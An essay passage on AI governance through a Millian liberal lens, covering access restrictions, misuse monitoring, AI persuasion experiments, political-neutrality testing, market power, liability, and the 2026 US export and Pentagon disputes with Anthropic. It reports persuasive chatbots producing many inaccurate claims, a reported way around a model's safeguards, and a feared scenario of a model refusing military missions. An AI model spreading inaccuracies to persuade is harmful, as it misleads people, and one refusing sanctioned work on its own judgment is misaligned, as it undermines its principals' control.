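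Identity checks are a modern version of Mill's register of poison buyers, and they restrict far fewer people than a ban does. Martin reports that Anthropic said in December it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. That ban treats a researcher who wants to warn banks about a flaw the same way as a thief, whereas checking her employer and project could let her continue. But criminals can steal identities, and a journalist protecting her sources from her own government has good reason not to give her name.

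Under liability rules, people are free to act until they hurt someone. Law & Liberty's *AI in a Free Society* defends this approach using rules that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool proposed for electronic speech in 1983. Under Pool's rules, the law punishes after the fact, and anyone who wants to regulate bears the burden of proof. These rules are good for speech and for most uses of AI, but they fail when the damage is more than anyone could pay for or when the attacker expects to die. They also require investigators to find the culprit, so Ball wants every high-stakes AI action that affects bystanders' safety or property to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, while people stay free to use AI anonymously in many other settings.

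A company can use different approaches for different capabilities. Full release backed by liability is appropriate for nearly all uses. Staged access suits hacking tools because defenders can use the time before wider release to patch vulnerabilities. The few biological abilities that could help someone cause an epidemic are the best candidates for lasting identity checks, since no patch will make them safe. These restrictions only work while no open model offers the same abilities.

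### Watching for misuse

Most of these restrictions require someone to watch what users do, which can also threaten liberty. People who think a company or the police may be reading their conversations will avoid asking their AI about an illness, a divorce or a banned book.

Two of Zuckerberg's proposals conflict. He wants labs to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but he also promises a private mode in which Meta couldn't see misuse to report it.

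False alarms make general monitoring worse than it sounds. In the earlier example, 100 of a billion users are planning mass harm. Suppose a detector catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about a million innocent people, and about one in 10,000 of the people flagged would be an attacker. Police who investigated everyone flagged would mostly be reading innocent people's private conversations. If the same detector watched just the million users of a restricted capability, it would flag only about 1,000 people.

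So liberals should prefer close monitoring of a few dangerous abilities to light monitoring of everything. Software on a user's own device could also refuse a dangerous request without reporting it, which would protect privacy but let the user keep trying. Controls on physical materials intrude even less. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences without knowing what the customer asked an AI. Hacking can't be controlled this way, because an attacker needs only a computer.

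### Measurements that could decide it

For biology, the most useful evidence would be a larger laboratory trial with current models, some participants with basic training, and a comparison group with only the internet. If trained people with AI still did no better than the comparison group, the case for restricting biology models would be much weaker. If they succeeded several times as often, releasing such a model's weights would be hard to defend.

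For hacking, researchers could compare the lag between closed and open models with the time ordinary organisations take to install an urgent fix. Staged access makes sense if most hospitals need two months to install one, but little sense if they need a year. Insurers and governments could also track how many attempted attacks succeed. Wide access is working if the success rate falls faster than the number of attempts rises.

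Testers could pose as users a lab has blocked and record how often they get the same help elsewhere, which would show how much restriction prevents. Labs could also publish how many serious unintended actions their agents take per million tasks.

People tend to interpret such results in favour of what they already believed. The laboratory trial had one safeguard against this, a survey designed to record how different results would change respondents' estimates of biological risk. The respondents were 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the next trial, Zuckerberg and his critics could each state publicly which result would change their minds about who should have access.

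## Open inquiry when AI takes part in science and public debate

Even if Zuckerberg and his critics announced which result would change their minds, the public would have to judge whether they kept their word, and AI would probably write many of the arguments on both sides. Mill defended open inquiry because he thought truth gains from such contests over time, though it doesn't win every one. He called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" people repeat, and claimed only that people keep rediscovering a true opinion until it becomes established.

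Even this modest claim has conditions. Many speakers must form their views independently, or they will all repeat one person's mistake. Listeners must be able to judge arguments, and true claims must generally be more persuasive than false ones. Mill could take much of this for granted. In 1859, a pamphleteer trying to mislead ten thousand people did so in print, where rivals could read the claims and answer them. With AI, a campaign can now hold ten thousand private conversations in an afternoon, and its rivals may never see any of them.

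Mill thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. Anyone with a chatbot can now get such arguments in a minute. But Mill also wanted people to hear opposing views from those who really hold them, and a chatbot will argue for whichever side its user requests.

### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o raised agreement by almost 12 points relative to a control group. Tailoring the argument to the individual,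 which many people fear most, never added more than one point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

As the models made more factual claims, a smaller share of those claims was accurate. About 81% of all claims were accurate, but GPT-4o's share fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. Under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims instead of the usual 6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%. Such a conversation would therefore contain roughly three times as many true claims as usual and seven times as many false ones.

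When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Campaigns therefore have no reason to prefer falsehoods, which is a little reassuring, but using them doesn't make a campaign less persuasive either.

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them included four world champions and chose the issues.

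| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers whose firm had collected for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI got participants to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus, and the canvassers got an extra 7 pence.

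These results count against Mill's assumption that listeners can judge what they hear. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a campaign for that long. One conversation probably matters little by election day. Nobody has measured the effect of talking to the same chatbot every day for years, which is closer to how people would use a personal agent.

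Each listener also heard only one persuader, so the experiments tested persuasion with no one arguing the other side. Mill's argument is about open debate, in which two equally fluent chatbots on opposite sides might offset each other's influence. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had the best AI, its suppliers could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

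### Whether people who share an AI become more alike

If millions of people take their arguments from the same few models, the number of independent speakers is much smaller than it looks. The best evidence so far concerns writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, had about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, which gave each writer a reason to use the AI, but those stories were more similar to each other than the stories written without it.

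Padmakumar and He (2024), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, found a similar effect in argumentative essays, but only when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback. People who used the version without this training wrote essays as varied as those of people who wrote alone. The similarity between essays may therefore depend on how a company trains its model. If so, different training could reduce it.

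Both studies are small and used models that are now old. They also don't show that people's opinions converge, since two essays can share a structure and still disagree. School textbooks and national newspapers made people more alike long before chatbots did. But the persuasion experiments suggest how opinions could converge. If a widely used model leans one way, it could push millions of people slightly in the same direction without anyone planning it.

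### Can a model be neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the obvious remedy, a politically neutral model, cannot be built. A moderate answer about abortion is also a political position. Refusing to answer favours whichever side is already stronger, and treating both sides with respect favours people who value tolerance. Developers also face technical obstacles, because models learn from biased text and from the judgements of people with their own political opinions.

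The argument rules out fewer kinds of neutrality than the title suggests. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures and neutral aims from neutral effects, and thought only neutral effects were plainly impossible. A football referee who applies the same rules to both teams is neutral in a useful sense, even though the better team usually wins. Liberals expect roughly this kind of neutrality from courts and could expect it from chatbots too.

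Fisher and colleagues agree that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse the question, sidestep it, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the bias. Across all its answers, a system can treat every user alike, mirror each user's politics, or disclose its leanings. A market can include many models with different leanings.

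Some of these methods are incompatible. A model can't treat all users alike and also mirror each user's values. Zuckerberg's promise of agents that share their users' values is closer to mirroring. A socialist and a libertarian might both be happy with such agents and never hear a good argument against their own views.

Presenting all reasonable views also requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tested models on questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought should get direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several sides 69% of the time. Most liberals would agree that a question about slavery doesn't need a balanced answer. But treating the question as settled is a moral judgement, so a liberal model can be fair to many views without being neutral about liberalism.

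### An even-handedness test, step by step

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test called Paired Prompts, in which the tester gives a model two matching requests on a political topic, one from each side. For example, the tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, and then for one defending the Republicans'. The full test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories and jokes as well as arguments.

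A second AI then grades each pair. It mainly checks whether both responses are equally helpful, so a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. It also checks whether the responses mention opposing arguments and whether the model refused either request.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
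| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. This is less worrying because GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some cases where the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked.

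A bigger limitation is that the test measures equal treatment rather than accuracy. A model that wrote equally polished essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would score well. The test also covers only single replies, mostly about American politics.

Other methods give very different results. *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, gave both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5 leaned left on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues. Both kinds of result can be right, because a model may argue well for either side on request and still lean to one side when a user asks what to think. The second situation probably matters more, since a user who asks for a one-sided essay knows she is getting one.

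### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Both companies have published rules for contested questions. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and offer several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. It should also stay accurate on sensitive topics, which addresses the gap in the even-handedness test.

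OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which includes the principle "Seek the truth together". Under it, OpenAI wants models to avoid steering users with an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user may ask for a partisan speech, but the model shouldn't drift towards her politics because of hints in the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical defence. Zuckerberg complained that a model had done the opposite with the letter on standardised testing.

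The companies differ more over how much to leave to the model. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, arguing that if its models chose which to obey based on what they thought was good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality for everyone. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. For example, Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was trying to influence them. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but judgement may work better in subtle cases that no rule covers. Anthropic admits that its approach is "not fully neutral" between ethical positions.

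Neither company promises that every product built on its models will be balanced. OpenAI has pledged never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Within the limits of its usage policy, Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it their perspective. A political party could therefore offer voters a partisan assistant, much as it can publish a partisan newspaper. That is compatible with open inquiry if voters know that the assistant belongs to the party.

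### When the government demands neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

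The complaint was partly fair. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers in pictures, which is a factual error regardless of motive. A government may also choose what it buys, and the order doesn't apply to private customers. Developers can satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing their instructions to the model.

But the order isn't neutral. It names one side's doctrine as a dogma and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the suspect concepts. Researchers disagree about how much these concepts explain, and a truthful model would report that disagreement. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A later president could replace DEI with nationalism, keep the rest of the order's wording, and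 call the result neutral too.

Officials have since narrowed the demand. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, left out the reference to DEI when he restated the principles for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He told agencies to collect documents from vendors and suggested that they might also ask for bias tests using paired prompts. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government.

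The final clause asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Pentagon issued its own contract templates in October, and its procurement chief said compliance with the White House directives was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

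A vague rule gives officials power even if they never cancel a contract. A company that can't tell which answers might lose it federal business has a reason to avoid anything the current administration dislikes. If training a separate model for the government is too expensive, the public will get the cautious version as well. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing suggests how much attention a large customer can command, though it doesn't make the test any worse.

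Mill faced a similar problem with public examinations. He wanted the state to check that children were learning, but feared that it would use the tests to control opinion. He proposed that on disputed subjects, examiners should test only whether students knew what opinions people held, on what grounds, and which writers defended them. A government could test AI the same way. It might ask a model to explain the case for and against affirmative action, then have supporters and opponents each judge whether it had stated their own side properly. Officials wouldn't have to decide which side was right, though they would still have to choose the topics.

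### Many competing systems

The Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people who build AI, would rather have many models compete than make one model neutral. Its *Build for Freedom, Not Control* cites Mill in arguing that truth comes from the clash of perspectives, and warns that centralised systems could gradually narrow what people think. The institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, have offered $1 million in cash and computing power for open-source AI that helps people seek truth.

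Having a range of AI models fits Mill's argument for free discussion, because it doesn't require anyone to define neutrality. It would also make it harder for a government or a company to bias every model at once. If one model gave a misleading account of a tax proposal, a user could ask another.

It is less clear whether she would do so. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so competition could favor models that flatter their users. They also note that users need to know each model's leanings to choose between models. Many small projects might build on the same open-weight model and inherit its mistakes. Grants of a few thousand dollars can pay for a useful debating tool but not for training a frontier model.

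Open systems also make persuasion cheaper. Hackenburg and colleagues used feedback on which replies changed minds to raise the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Such a model could help small charities compete with well-funded rivals, but fraudsters and foreign governments could use it too. A liberal should probably accept this risk, except where open models involve the few kinds of hazardous knowledge that might justify limits. A ban on persuasive AI would be hard to enforce against a small model that anyone can copy, and it would mostly silence people who obey the law.

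### Mathematics that anyone can check

Mathematics should be the easiest case for open inquiry, because an author's delivery doesn't make a proof more convincing. Suppose an AI company posts 700 new proofs by a model it hasn't released. Anyone can check them for errors. If a mathematician finds an error and the company withdraws the paper containing it the next day, science is working as Popper hoped.

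Suppose also that 300 of the papers come with proof code that a computer can check. In a proof language such as Lean, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program verifies every step. A student in Lagos can run the check without trusting the company or knowing anyone there. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof. The other 400 papers need human readers, and if each took a specialist a week, one person would need nearly eight years to check them all.

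People can check a proof without understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. Some mathematicians complained that the proof didn't show why the theorem was true. Accepting a theorem whose proof only computers have checked comes close to the unexamined belief that Mill feared. But people may often be able to recover the ideas behind such a proof, particularly with help from AI.

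Outsiders can't check how the results came about. Unless the company says how many problems the model attempted, they can't tell whether the 700 proofs came from 1,000 problems or 100,000. Without access to the model, other mathematicians also can't find out whether a better prompt would have solved more, or try the model on a problem that the company didn't choose.

Mathematicians have dealt with private methods before. Nobody else could produce Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, but once he had written them down, other mathematicians could prove them. By that standard the company's 700 papers would be open, and withholding them until the model's release would help nobody. But Ramanujan was one man, whereas a few companies could end up deciding which of thousands of problems get solved, and when. Astronomers have faced a similar problem of access, because few universities can afford a giant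 telescope. Committees of scientists award observing time, and the data usually become public later. AI companies could give outside mathematicians time on unreleased models in the same way.

Other sciences need this access more, because no program can verify that a drug is safe or that a minimum wage reduces employment. If an unreleased model reached such a conclusion from private data, other researchers would have to trust the company or repeat the work from the beginning.

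Open inquiry also needs people who can judge results and ask new questions. Graduate students in mathematics who expect AI to do most of the proving may decide against an academic career. If many do, there could be fewer people able to judge which theorems matter, even as more theorems are proved than ever.

### Testing whether truth still gains

Persuasion research still lacks an experiment that gives each listener two AI advocates, one defending a true claim and the other a false one. If listeners moved towards the truth and were still there months later, Mill's argument would hold even when the speakers are AIs. If they moved towards whichever side made more claims, debates would need new rules. Limits on length and speed are good candidates because they removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. Researchers could also test whether a third AI that checks facts during the conversation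 helps listeners notice errors.

To measure convergence, researchers could randomly assign people to use one model, several models or none for a year, and compare how varied each group's opinions and arguments became. The Cosmos Institute's case would be much stronger if the group using several models stayed as varied in its opinions and arguments as the group using none.

In mathematics, the main thing to track is how long the public has to wait for a model that can reproduce a lab's private results. A wait of a few months would be a minor inconvenience. If it grew to several years, outsiders could still verify the results but would have little say in which problems get studied.

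## Free enterprise, market power and state control of AI companies

The better other companies can compete with an AI lab, the sooner outsiders can get a model as good as the lab's private one. The case for free enterprise also depends on this competition. Mill defended free trade because buyers can go elsewhere, and Friedman defended capitalism partly because it disperses power. An AI company that no competitor could catch up with would undermine both arguments, and so would a government that decided which AI companies could sell to whom.

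### Can other companies keep up?

Competing at the frontier is extremely expensive. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, while Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. The five companies Yank-Jacobs discusses own two-thirds of the world's compute, so a start-up with a better idea may have to rent computers from a competitor. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

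Carvalho gives two further reasons to expect concentration. A company can sell AI to the whole world from a few places, and nearly every other industry will need it. He imagines governments exempting AI companies from ordinary rules to speed up development, which would let those companies buy up much of the energy and logistics industries. But he thinks this depends on how cheaply and easily rivals can catch up with the best models.

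Competitors have so far caught up fairly quickly. OpenAI nearly matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos within weeks, and AISI puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Prices are also falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

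Falling prices don't prove that an industry is competitive, though, because a monopolist also cuts its prices when its costs fall. Suppose customers would use 100 units of a service if it were free, and one fewer for every dollar added to the price. If each unit costs $60 to provide, competing firms will charge about $60, while a monopolist makes the most profit at $80. If the cost then falls to $20, competing firms will charge about $20, but the monopolist will charge $60, and its margin will have doubled from $20 to $40. The gap between price and cost is therefore better evidence of market power than the price trend, as long as the cost includes what the company spent on training.

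Distillation helps rivals catch up. A rival could send a leading model a million hard questions and train its own model on the answers. At ten cents each, the answers would cost $100,000, probably far less than working out how to produce equally good ones independently. The rival would still need a decent model and plenty of compute. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

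Liberals can reasonably disagree about whether distillation is theft or competition. Companies have long bought each other's products to learn from them, and the labs trained their own models on other people's writing. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors, and a lab that rivals can copy within weeks may never recover its training costs. It can protect itself by keeping its best model private, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. The gap between private models could then grow while the gap between public ones stayed at a few months.

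Market share in a single year doesn't show whether a company has lasting power or a temporary lead, so other measures are more useful. The leading company's share would be 60% every year whether one company led for ten years or ten companies led for one year each.

| Measure | Temporary lead | Lasting market power |
|---|---|---|
| Which company leads | Changes every year or two | The same one through several generations of models |
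| Time rivals need to match the best private model | Months, and not growing | Longer with each generation |
| Price compared with full cost | The gap closes as rivals catch up | The gap stays wide for years |
| Customers' response to a better rival | Many switch | Few switch, because moving their records is hard |
| New companies at the frontier | Some succeed with rented compute | Only owners of large data centres succeed |

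Public evidence on the first two measures suggests that leads are temporary. The last measure is more worrying. Meta caught up in October, but it is one of the five companies that own most of the compute.

### Does competition make AI safer?

Competition benefits customers but can endanger other people. Suppose a company gains 2 units by releasing a model before it has finished testing, and this carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs society 1,000. The company would bear only a hundredth of that loss, or 10, so its expected loss is 0.1. It therefore releases the model, even though society's expected loss is 10, nearly all of which is an externality.

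If five companies take the same gamble, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%. If one conscientious company drops out, the chance falls only to 3.9%, and that company loses customers to the other four. A monopolist would be under less pressure to release early, because nobody could take its customers while it finished testing. It would wait if early release were worth only 0.05 to it.

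That is a weak argument for monopoly. If early release were worth even 0.2 to the monopolist, it would still release early and impose the same expected loss of 10, and its customers would have no other supplier. A better solution is to make companies bear more of the loss. In the original example, the company would wait if it had to bear more than a fifth of the damage, because a fifth is 200, and a 1% chance of losing 200 cancels out the gain of 2 from early release.

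Liability is meant to do this by making the company pay for whatever damage it causes. If it had to pay the full 1,000, it would expect to lose 10 and would wait. But a company worth 150 can't lose more than that, so it expects to lose at most 1.5 and still releases the model. Higher damages make no difference, because the company would be bankrupt either way.

The law could instead require the company to buy insurance for the full 1,000 before release. A fair premium would be 10, so the company would look for ways to reduce the risk. If a safeguard costing 1 cut the chance of an accident to 0.05%, the premium would fall to 0.5, and the company would spend 1.5 in total instead of 10. The best feature of insurance is that it rewards a company for safety before anyone gets hurt.

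An insurer can go bankrupt too. It also has no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a flaw shared by many models could produce all its claims at once. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to carry insurance but caps what the industry owes after an accident, so any damage above the cap is again an externality.

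Licensing doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. A regulator who compared the company's gain of 2 with society's expected loss of 10 would refuse permission. But she has to estimate the chance of an accident. If an accident would cause a loss of 1,000, she should refuse when the chance is above 1 in 500. If the loss would be a million, she should refuse when the chance is above 1 in 500,000, and she couldn't determine that with any existing test. She might also refuse too often, since people will blame her for an accident but seldom for delaying a medicine.

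Dean Ball would leave most of the checking to private bodies that the government authorises. In a 2025 version of his proposal, labs that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Private bodies could hire better engineers than most agencies can and update their rules faster than a legislature. But a certifier has even less to lose than a lab. A certifier worth 5 would lose at most 0.05 in expectation by passing the model in the example, so a fee of 0.1 would be enough to tempt it. The government could inspect certifiers and close the careless ones before an accident, but safety would then still depend on a public regulator.

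Liability and insurance are still good remedies for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent deleting a company's accounts. For losses too large for anyone to pay, somebody needs the power to refuse permission in advance. In 2026 the American government began to use such a power, though no law clearly created it.

### From a voluntary order to withdrawn models

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on advanced AI. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking ability. Labs may volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and to choose those partners with officials. Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

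Just Security, a legal forum, argued that a mandatory permit scheme would have needed authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department instead used its existing power over exports to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone.

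The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) describes reports that Amazon had told the administration about a way around the safeguards, and that the White House feared Chinese access. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and said it would start restoring access the next day (post reproduced in Willison, 2026).

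The government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On 26 June OpenAI released the model to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. RANE quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration cleared a full release about 12 days later. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding who got early access, which the labs had previously decided themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

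Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

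The security case for acting quickly is serious, because officials can't wait for Congress to debate a bill if criminals or a hostile government can use a model to break into hospitals. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Some critics suspect revenge, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the withdrawal largely to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The GPT-5.6 delay is some evidence against this, because OpenAI was on good enough terms with the Pentagon to have signed a contract for classified work.

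But even well-meaning officials can misuse a secret power over releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, warns that a government able to block a lab's revenue can extract concessions from it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

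Anthropic's feud with the administration began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to deem Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it. Judge Rita Lin recounts these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

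Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
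|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A narrower military procurement law | A broader supply-chain law from 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, because a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

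Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's claim that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude also made little sense if he feared sabotage.

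The appeals court majority looked at what Anthropic could do, in a ruling that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. Anthropic has no switch to turn Claude off remotely, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse some missions.

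Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law, which lists acts such as sabotage, as aimed at people who deceive the government. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly argues that the court confused openly stated licence terms with hostile acts.

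The two courts were interpreting different laws, so each could be right about the law it interpreted, but their explanations of the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

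### Who decides how an army uses AI?

The government has a good argument against depending on a supplier that could withdraw its product during a war. In a democracy, elected officials control the army, and such a supplier would take some of that control. The Pentagon's memorandum cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, though Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the military. A republican should take this argument seriously, because the same objection to depending on a company's goodwill applies to a billion users of one assistant.

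But the Pentagon could solve this problem by buying from another company. Lin accepted that it was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon declares a supplier a security threat and makes defence contractors stop buying from it too, it is punishing the supplier for refusing. Hegseth's February ban went this far, since it would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude to run its payroll.

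The companies' strongest argument is freedom of contract, because Anthropic stated its terms openly and the Pentagon had worked under them. The free-speech argument depends on proving why officials acted, and the courts disagreed about that. The property argument is the weakest, because liberals have long let governments control dangerous goods that people own, such as poisons. Ownership still entitles a company to notice, reasons and a hearing before it loses its business, except in a real emergency.

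### Rules for a liberal licensing system

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The law Amodei later outlined would also need such a process.

Congress would have to name the dangers that justify a refusal, such as material help with making a virus, and publish the threshold for each, because a company that doesn't know the rule can't follow it or show that an official has broken it. The test questions could stay secret so that labs can't train models to pass them.

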